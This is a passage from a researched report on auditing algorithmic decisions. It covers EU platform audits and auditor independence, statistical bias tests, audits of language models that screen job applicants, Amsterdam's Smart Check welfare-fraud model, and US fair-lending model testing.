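The simplest safeguard is to sample live decisions without warning. The auditor picks, say, 500 application numbers from last month and asks for the complete files the same day. She can contact some of the applicants to confirm what the lender told them. The EU's detailed rules for platform audits forbid platforms to interfere with the choice of sample and require auditors to justify its size and how they chose it. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) argue that platform audits should rest on spot checks of this kind, and warn that a sample drawn after a platform has removed content leaves out everything it removed. A lender's list of current customers similarly leaves out everyone it refused, so the auditor should draw her sample from all the applications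 the lender received.

Firms also need to keep a fixed copy of each model version. The auditor can then rerun the 500 applications on the version that first scored them, and every score should match the log. If some do not, the lender has supplied the wrong version or the log is inaccurate. Without fixed versions, an audit may describe a system that no longer exists. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four platform audit reports. In one, the accounting firm KPMG conceded that it could not tell whether TikTok's settings for recommendations had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made. A credit model changes far less often than TikTok's recommendations, so a lender can keep every version without much effort.

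A newer safeguard hides which queries belong to the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a protocol with three steps:

1. The auditor and the firm agree on a large set of applications, perhaps 10,000.
2. The firm runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic seal, so that it can't change them later.
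3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random few thousand through a technique called private information retrieval. The firm cannot see which ones she took, and she learns nothing about the rest.

A firm that wanted to deceive her would have to falsify answers throughout the large set, which makes it easier to catch. To catch it, the auditor includes some secret checks, applications for which she already knows the model's real answer, for instance because somebody submitted them as an ordinary customer. If the firm falsifies a share *s* of its answers, the auditor has *k* checks, and each check has a chance *q* of going unrecognised, then

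chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × *s*)ᵏ

With 20 checks and *q* at 0.8, the auditor has a 56% chance of catching a firm that falsifies 5% of its answers, and an 81% chance if it falsifies 10%.

Godinot and colleagues simulated the protocol on credit-card records, the COMPAS data and a collection of social media posts. The chance of detection often roughly doubled compared with an ordinary audit of the same size. It stayed very low for the posts, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data and the gap to be hidden was under one percentage point. The method is fast, taking about 0.12 seconds per retrieval from a gigabyte of answers. It reveals no more about the model than an ordinary audit does, which partly answers the trade-secret objection. But somebody must have the power to make the firm take part, and the auditor must obtain the secret checks elsewhere, which is harder for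 loans than for a website that anyone can use.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Even an auditor with full access has a reason not to look closely if the firm she audits can replace her. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. Zornetta explains that under the DSA, however, an auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, be paid according to the result, or serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers the most advanced AI models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also reject payment by result, and warn that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

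The DSA's limits allow an auditor to give no conclusion on duties that a regulator is investigating, as happened with the social network X. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed the risks from its content recommendations, advertising and moderation. The European Commission was already investigating X over the same duties. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on any duty that the Commission was investigating, following guidance from an industry group it belongs to along with EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

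Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 platform audits. In its audit of Facebook, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and points out that an outside check is most useful where a regulator already suspects a violation. The three firms also declined to give any opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. They had a legal right to all the relevant data, so lack of access does not explain this.

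Yet the auditors did criticise their clients. According to Compact (2026), every report in the first round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, and 19 of the 23 platforms in the second round received negative opinions. Many of the faults were narrow, though. Zornetta's table shows Google Maps complying fully with 70 of 74 duties and partly with the other four. The pornography site Pornhub, which refuses to introduce age checks across its whole site, is a better example of an auditor being critical. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has now rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, so an auditor can criticise a client and still keep it. Auditors can also be wrong. FTI found that X gave researchers the access to data that the law requires, which contradicted the Commission's preliminary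 findings.

Audits of lenders and employers could turn out better than this record suggests, because a second auditor can recalculate a difference in refusal rates from the same logs. Platforms, by contrast, have to assess open-ended "systemic risks", for example to public debate, and no one has settled what a good assessment looks like. Albert notes that the platform auditors reached consistently positive conclusions on one narrow duty, to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, because it was easy to check. The exception was FTI, which could not verify that X had kept them.

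Even when the audit question is precise, a firm can still dismiss an auditor who gives an unwelcome answer. Solarova and colleagues mention publicly funded auditing bodies and regular rotation of audit firms as alternatives. Rotation would not have helped with X, which was very willing to change auditors. Having the regulator assign auditors from an approved list, and pay them from a fee charged to the audited firms, would be more effective, but there would need to be enough qualified auditors to choose from. A cheaper reform would let firms keep choosing their auditors but require the regulator's consent to replace one.

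## Testing a system for bias

An auditor can use an employer's or lender's records to compare how the system treats different groups. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide what to count, whom to compare and how large a gap must be to matter.

### What to count and whom to compare

The retail chain's recruiter opened only the résumés that the ranking tool scored highest, so an auditor testing the tool should count whose résumés were opened. Counting hires would mix the tool's effect with the recruiter's. If the recruiter favoured women at interview, the hiring figures could hide the fact that the tool ranked them too low.

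The auditor then chooses which groups to compare. A tool can select women and older applicants at normal rates overall and still reject most women over 50, so she should also check combinations. But each division leaves fewer people in each group, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If she tests 20 groups by the usual 5% standard, a fair tool will fail one of the tests on average. She should name the groups in advance and require stronger evidence from each test when she runs many.

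The comparison pool should contain everyone who could have got the job. It should leave out those who couldn't, such as applicants for a driving job who have no licence, because they blur the result. But a requirement can itself discriminate. If an employer demands five years of unbroken work and the auditor leaves out everyone who lacks it, she won't see how many mothers the rule excluded. When a requirement is open to doubt, she should calculate the gap between groups both with and without the applicants who fail it.

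### How large the gap is and whether chance explains it

Suppose the tool selects 10 of 50 women and 30 of 100 men at one shop. Over a year across the whole chain, it selects 1,350 of 5,000 women and 3,000 of 10,000 men. The auditor divides the women's selection rate by the men's to get the impact ratio. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate.

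She also needs to know whether chance could have produced the gap. The two-proportion z-test divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary if the tool treated everyone alike:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for both groups together. At the shop, *p* is 40 out of 150, so the gap of 0.10 has a typical variation of 0.077 and *z* is 1.3. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a *z* that far from zero only 5% of the time.

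| | One shop | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 20% | 27% |
| Men selected | 30% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Investigate | No concern |
| z | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Chance of so large a gap if the tool is fair | About 19% | About 0.01% |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.36 to 1.25 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The rule of thumb and the significance test disagree in both cases. For the shop, the auditor should conclude that she does not know whether the tool is biased, because the interval ranges from severe discrimination against women to a clear advantage for them. Two more women on the shortlist would have raised the ratio to 0.80. With so few applicants, a fair tool would produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in five. She should add data from earlier months or similar shops. At the same selection rates, about 115 women and 230 men would be enough for a significant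 result.

For the chain, she should conclude that the gap is real and look for its cause, even though the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. If the tool had selected women at the men's rate, 150 more of them would have reached a recruiter. But a statistically significant gap isn't necessarily important. With half a million applicants of each sex, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be significant. An auditor should therefore report the ratio, its interval and the number of people affected, so that nobody relies on one figure.

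Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule because they give false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes different tests for large and small groups, and a minimum detectable gap for each group size. Auditors would have to report any gap below that minimum as inconclusive.

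The four-fifths rule's official standing is also in doubt. The rule comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, and the federal personnel office dropped them from 31 July. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, has sent its own plan to rescind them to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. No final rule had appeared by early December.

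Former EEOC leaders object that the Supreme Court has long treated the ban on disparate impact as enforceable, according to Husch Blackwell. Their argument is stronger in practice, because an agency can withdraw its guidelines but not the statute, and a rejected applicant can still sue. An employer that stopped testing in 2027 would save a little work but would enter any such lawsuit without knowing its own disparate-impact figures.

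### Looking for the cause

A gap for the whole chain may come from the jobs people applied for. Suppose the chain's 15,000 applicants wanted either warehouse jobs or shop jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 700 of 1,750 | 2,000 of 5,000 | 40% |
| Shop jobs | 650 of 3,250 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% |
| All jobs | 1,350 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 10,000 | Differs: 27% and 30% |

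For each kind of job, the tool selected women and men at the same rate. Women did worse overall only because more of them applied for shop jobs, which were harder to get. The auditor can report that the tool did not favour men over women who applied for the same job, but she might still ask whether the chain's advertising steered women towards shop jobs.

If the gap had remained within each job, she would change one feature at a time, such as career breaks, and rescore the applications to see which feature closed it. She has to be careful about which explanations she accepts. The chain might say that women had lower ratings from past managers, and that men with the same ratings did no better. If those managers rated women unfairly low, comparing men and women with the same ratings would hide that discrimination.

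Ferrara offers a way to look for discrimination that equal selection rates hide. A model might lower women's scores for one feature and raise them for another, so that the effects cancel. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each applicant's score, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's sex from those contributions. Ferrara takes better-than-chance predictions as proof that the first model treats the groups differently. That seems too strong for hiring, because if the women in the pool have shorter careers, the contributions will differ even when the model applies the same rule to everyone. Successful predictions are still a reason to check which feature the second model used to identify the applicant's sex.

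### Error rates that cannot all be equal

Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. If the truth comes out later, as when a court learns which defendants police arrested again, the auditor can compare mistakes as well. For a system that flags people as risky, there are three common measures:

- Precision is the share of flagged people who really do reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag.
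- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the system flags anyway.

All three sound like things that ought to be equal for every group. They cannot be if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who reoffend, unless the system makes no mistakes at all. The measures are tied together by simple arithmetic:

false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

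where *b* is the base rate. Take two groups of 1,000 people and a system with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the system flags | 400 | 240 |
| Everyone the system flags | 571 | 343 |
| People it flags wrongly | 171 | 103 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 34% | 15% |

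Innocent people are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

This result grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict reoffending. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, journalists reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have been labelled low risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both sides' figures could be right because the police had rearrested a larger share of the black defendants. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and others then proved that when rearrest rates differ between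 groups, no imperfect score can meet both sides' standards of fairness.

A court could instead require equal false positive and miss rates. If both were 20% in the two groups above, precision would be 80% in one and 63% in the other, so a judge would have to trust a flag less for some defendants than for others. The choice depends on who a mistake would harm. When a false flag means jail or a fraud investigation, there is a strong case for putting the false positive rate first, because the people harmed are innocent.

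Base rates also need checking, because part of the difference between groups may reflect where the police looked. COMPAS's critics and defenders both counted arrests, and Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how extra patrols in one neighbourhood lead to more recorded crime there, which then attracts more patrols.

### Estimating ethnicity from a name and address

All these tests need to know who belongs to which group. American lenders and auditors who lack this information often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables of surnames and neighbourhoods. For each group, it multiplies two numbers, and then divides by the total for all groups:

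P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose that 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 30% are Black, leaving other groups aside. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 100,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black. The chance that she is Black is therefore 1.8 / (0.7 + 1.8), or 72%, up from 30% based on her surname alone. The method assumes that, within each group, people with her surname are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way as everyone else.

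An auditor might now label her Black, with a 28% chance of being wrong. Across many applicants, such errors distort the measured gap, making it either too large or too small. Suppose the method labels 1,000 applicants Black, 800 of them correctly, and 3,000 white, 2,700 of them correctly. If the lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones regardless of where they live, the auditor will measure approval rates of 54% and 68%. The measured gap is 14 points instead of the true 20 because each labeled group includes people of the other race.

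But the errors are not random. The method most easily recognises Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and these may be poorer areas with lower approval rates:

| | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 800, of whom 40% approved | 300, of whom 70% approved |
| White applicants | 200, of whom 50% approved | 2,700, of whom 72% approved |
| Rate the auditor measures | 42% | 72% |

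The true rates are 48% for all Black applicants and 70% for all white ones, a gap of 22 points. The auditor measures a gap of 30 points because, by using her labels, she is partly comparing poor neighbourhoods with rich ones. Instead of assigning labels, she can weight each applicant by the probability that they belong to each group, but this understates any gap between people who share a surname and a neighbourhood. The best check is to ask a few hundred applicants for their ethnicity, compare the answers with her estimates and correct for the errors she finds.

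### The European rule on sensitive data

Many European countries don't record ethnicity in their census, so auditors there have no census data on ethnicity to start from. The GDPR also restricts the use of "special category" data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on that list, so a firm can test for gaps between men and women without special permission.

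The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. The European Union's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. It gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which can exclude some groups from a service even if it is not high-risk. The permission already applies, so that providers can test their systems before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

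According to Cuatrecasas, the processing must be strictly necessary, meaning that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and the firm must secure the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists limits on access and onward sharing, and notes that the change does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

The rule usefully removes a legal excuse for not testing, but it does not give a lender any data. The lender still has to ask applicants for their ethnicity, and some will reasonably refuse to tell a company that is deciding whether to lend them money. Once the lender has deleted the data, it may have to ask again before next year's test.

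### Changing only the name

In a paired test, an auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the name or another trait. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to field experiments in which researchers sent matched fictitious applications to real employers. In the best-known, from 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of about two percentage points.

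Software makes this much easier, because the auditor can give both versions to the same decision-maker, thousands of times. She then needs a test suited to pairs. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer tell her nothing about the gap, so McNemar's test uses only those that split. If *b* pairs favour one name and *c* pairs favour the other, she calculates

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

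and treats a result above 3.84 as significant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings and asked whether to call each candidate. In 953 pairs the model chose only the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the Black-sounding one. The result is 186, which rules out chance. The gap is 510 in 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

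Paired tests detect disparate treatment but can easily miss disparate impact. A credit model that never receives the applicant's name will give the same score to two applications that differ only in name, however heavily it penalises applicants from the neighbourhoods where most Black applicants live. An auditor of such a model needs to compare real outcomes across groups. Paired tests suit language models that receive the whole résumé, including the name.

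### Language models that screen job applicants

Four audits of language models in 2026 reached different conclusions. Gao and colleagues found that the bias had mostly reversed since 2023. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran) found no reliable difference between groups. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues) found that models suggested higher salaries for men. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi) found that the bias depended on how the employer worded the job advert.

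| Audit | What differed between applications | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each for race | Oldest model: 2.12 points in favour of white names. The rest: no clear gap, or up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | 5 models, 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
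| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words | 5 models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | Salary 0.98% to 2.82% higher for male versions |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated sex or ethnicity, and the advert | 6 small models, 40 adverts for sex and 20 pairs of adverts for ethnicity | Some wording lowers scores for women and for non-white candidates |

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured white and male names. Most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's models favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026. The researchers suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then reduced it, but they did not test this. Vohra and Ravikiran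 used recent models and found a difference of 0.2 points between Black and white applicants in shortlisting, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This interval rules out an average gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

Results also depend on what researchers ask the model to produce. One DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, but another gave men higher salaries when Keita and colleagues asked for a figure. An employer that tested only interview decisions could miss a bias in pay.

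Keita and colleagues changed much more than a name. Their female versions might describe an "understanding" professional and their male versions a "technical" one, so a model could respond to those words rather than to the candidate's sex. To separate the two effects, they also swapped the descriptions between the sexes in 300 résumés. The male-coded words raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of the eight, and there accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. People do describe men and women differently, so the full gap may be realistic, but the candidate's sex alone explains only part of it.

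Kitahara and Yamaguchi also varied the advert. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the models' scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered them for non-white candidates. On their scale, 0 means that two sets of scores overlap completely and 1 means that every score in one set is higher than every score in the other. The effect was 0.31 for women and between 0.65 and 0.76 for the non-white groups, which is large. But they used models small enough for a home computer, and they told each model the candidate's sex or ethnicity outright, which a résumé rarely does. In the experiment on sex, the job titles changed along with the wording, from sales strategist to patient care coordinator, for example, so some of that effect may come from the job.

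The layout of a test can matter as much as the applicants' names. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, the candidate listed first in the request gained 0.11 places, at least as much as any group gained or lost. The models always gave a tie when the four résumés were identical except for the names, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described such lists as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. A tie in such an obvious test is therefore poor evidence of how a model ranks real applicants, who all differ. The researchers made the test less obvious by putting the names on résumés of varying quality.

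The researchers also caught their own mistake. A change in the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the applications with Black names in that sample were weaker. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

Their audit was also limited to 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision and minimal instructions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which adding realistic job details produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias. An employer therefore cannot rely on a published audit of the model it uses. It needs to run paired tests with its own instructions, adverts and typical résumés, vary the order of candidates, and repeat the tests when the provider updates the model.

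Most of the gaps in these audits are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. If a model shortlists 30% of white applicants and 28% of equally qualified Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.93. For an employer with 10,000 Black applicants, that means 200 people lost an interview because of their names. Human review may not help them. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a biased model and followed it up to 90% of the time.

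### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model for bias before using it, corrected the bias it found, and then abandoned the model after a live trial. The city wanted the model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their homes. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, is based on the city's code and documents and on tests the city ran for the journalists.

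The city chose an interpretable model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), with 15 features that did not include sex, nationality or ethnicity. It trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

For the first test, staff ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and investigated the ones it flagged again, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

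| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Because these rates differed, the measures could not all agree.

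The city decided to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. The model was more biased than the caseworkers, who wrongly investigated women more often than men but non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

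To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases with nothing to find. The model therefore learned a weaker link between risk and the features that non-Western applicants tended to share. In a new test, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The City of Amsterdam stated in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

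As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also left full-time parents, who already received more false flags than other applicants, at a greater disadvantage. The mathematics shows only that the measures cannot all be equal when base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports overstates it in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once, but reweighting old cases adds no information about who made a mistake.

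From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and those the model prompted were hardly more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers had started. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

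The model probably prompted too many investigations because it had learned from files in which most cases were suspicious, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants and put too many of them above the cut-off of 0.56. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants, who may also have differed from those of 2021. Chance could account for some of the reversal, because three months of applications, divided by sex and nationality, leave few wrong flags in each group.

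The design of the trial made the cause of the new gaps harder to find. Because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers, the city could not compare the model's decisions with theirs on the same summer's applications. If the city had sent a random third of the applications to caseworkers, it would have known whether the gaps came from the model or from a change in who was applying. Privacy law barred the journalists from seeing individual records, so they had to trust the city's totals. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier figures.

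According to the Pulitzer Center, the city followed emerging best practice and invested a great deal of time and money. The system still failed, but the city discovered this within three months in a live trial because it kept checking which flags were wrong and for whom.

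## How bank examiners make lenders test and replace their models

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check, whereas American banks test their credit models largely because federal examiners visit regularly and ask for the results. Lenders have done this for decades, so their experience is the best evidence of what happens when the law makes organisations look for bias in their own models. In 2026 the federal government withdrew much of its support for this system.

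### Inspection without a complaint

Two federal statutes forbid discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages. Borrowers can sue under both. Regulators such as the CFPB also have supervision, a power that is rare in discrimination law. They routinely send examiners to a lender's offices, even when they don't suspect anything. The examiners look for evidence of discrimination and can tell the lender to correct weaknesses in its testing. If the lender does not, the regulator can begin formal enforcement.

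The EEOC enforces employment law almost entirely in response to individual complaints, and a job applicant who does not know how a ranking tool treated other people has little to report. Bank examiners can act without a complaint. A bank also cannot replace an examiner who reaches an unwelcome conclusion, the way X replaced its auditor.

Examinations are confidential, so outsiders knew little about how this worked in practice until *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reported interviews with 35 people. They were, by main role: 11 engineers, 10 people from outside firms such as vendors, seven lawyers and seven regulators. Everyone who worked at an institution covered by the lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team. Nearly all of them believed they had to test their models, and they said that examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. One lawyer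 said their bank spent more time worrying about regulators than about lawsuits, "because we go through fair lending exams all the time".

Testing seems to be rarer where nobody examines the models. An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular bias testing there and did not expect any until the law required it. Another pointed out that testing can increase a firm's legal risk if it has no duty to test, presumably because someone could use the results to sue it.

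The interviews cannot show how many refused applicants got loans because of this work. Researchers would have to compare approval gaps at similar lenders with and without examinations to find out. Black and colleagues found participants through their own networks and referrals, and spoke to nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. A bank without a fair lending team would have had few suitable people to interview, so the finding that every covered institution had one is weaker than it sounds. Some participants may have made their procedures sound tidier than they are, though many criticised their employers freely. Their accounts describe practice shortly before the federal changes.

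### From risk rating to disparity test

Suppose a bank wants to replace its scorecard for personal loans with boosted trees. Its staff first give the new model a risk rating, based mainly on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the highest rating and the deepest testing, while one that predicts how many people will phone the call centre gets little testing.

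The next step, a feature review, is meant to prevent disparate treatment. Reviewers check that no feature is a protected trait or an obvious stand-in for one, and that each has an understandable link to repaying a loan. They also calculate how strongly each feature correlates with protected traits. According to a former regulator, institutions often keep lists of red features, which they ban, yellow features, which they analyse further, and green features, which they accept. For the new loan model, religion would be red, postcode might be yellow and missed payments green.

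Reviewers mostly look at features one at a time, so a feature review can miss that a machine-learning model with 500 trees can combine several features rated green into a fairly good guess at an applicant's ethnicity. The riskiest models therefore also get a disparity test, which compares results across groups.

Lenders usually estimate race from names and addresses for this test. The CFPB described the method in a 2014 paper, and lenders took this as a sign that they could use it. Federal law lets them ask applicants about race for testing, but Black and colleagues observe that lenders have little incentive to ask while regulators accept estimates.

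Many lenders calculate the impact ratio. Another common measure is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores. If white applicants average 680, Black applicants average 650 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.5. Unlike the impact ratio, this figure does not depend on where the bank sets its cut-off.

One bank instead compared the default rate that the model predicted for each group with the group's actual past rate. If 6% of white borrowers and 9% of Black borrowers had defaulted, and the model predicted about those rates, the bank rated the model's fair lending risk as low. This test catches a model that exaggerates a past difference, but it passes any model that reproduces the difference, even if another model would predict defaults equally well and refuse fewer Black applicants.

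Regulators never prescribed a method, and lenders' practices differ greatly. One engineer said they had hardly seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in the same way. Most lenders test only for discrimination by race and sex, although the law also covers age, religion, national origin and other traits. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often did not statistically test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change. So a bank can have a fair lending team and a written procedure and still not test some of the models it uses to decide who gets a loan.

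### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If the test shows a gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. The search began as a response to legal risk. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B warned that a practice with a disparate impact might be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. A bank that had never looked for such means would have struggled to argue that none existed.

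Most of the lenders interviewed relied on drop-one analysis. The analyst removes one feature, retrains the model, measures its accuracy and gap, then puts the feature back and removes the next. With 30 features, this produces 30 alternative models. The method suits a simple scorecard, but boosted trees can often get the same information from the remaining features. If the analyst removes length of residence, for example, the trees may learn much the same thing from time in the current job and the age of the oldest bank account.

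A few lenders train thousands of candidate models, varying the features, the number and depth of the trees, and other settings. They then keep the model with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. This search has a reasonable chance of success because equally accurate models can refuse different people, which is known as the Rashomon effect.

In the invented example below, the bank receives 20,000 applications a year, 16,000 from white applicants and 4,000 from Black applicants. The AUC column shows each model's accuracy.

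| Candidate | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.850 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Without postcode | 0.848 | 60% | 46% | 0.77 |
| Without length of residence | 0.838 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Wide search, candidate A | 0.849 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Wide search, candidate B | 0.843 | 59% | 53% | 0.90 |
| Wide search, candidate C | 0.835 | 58% | 55% | 0.95 |

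The bank's choice depends on how much accuracy it will give up:

- If it accepts no loss at all, it keeps the original model.
- If it accepts a loss of 1%, the AUC must be at least 0.8415. Drop-one analysis then offers only the model without postcode, which approves 40 more Black applicants a year. The wide search offers candidate B, which approves 320 more.
- If it accepts a loss of 2%, the limit is 0.833 and the bank can choose candidate C, which approves 400 more.

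The bank should then measure the chosen model's gap again on applications that were not used in the search. Among thousands of candidates, some will have a small gap in the test data by luck, and a search for the smallest gap tends to pick them.

In experiments on credit models, FinRegLab and Stanford found that automated searches reduced disparities more than dropping features did, with a smaller loss of accuracy. An engineer told Black and colleagues that an automated method had worked far better at one firm than drop-one analysis.

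Removing a gap completely may sacrifice much of a model's benefit, though. In Blattner and colleagues' test on US credit files, the targeted audit that closed the approval gap also gave up about 27% of the black box's gain over giving everyone the same score. A bank that allows only a 1% or 2% loss should expect to close only part of such a gap.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

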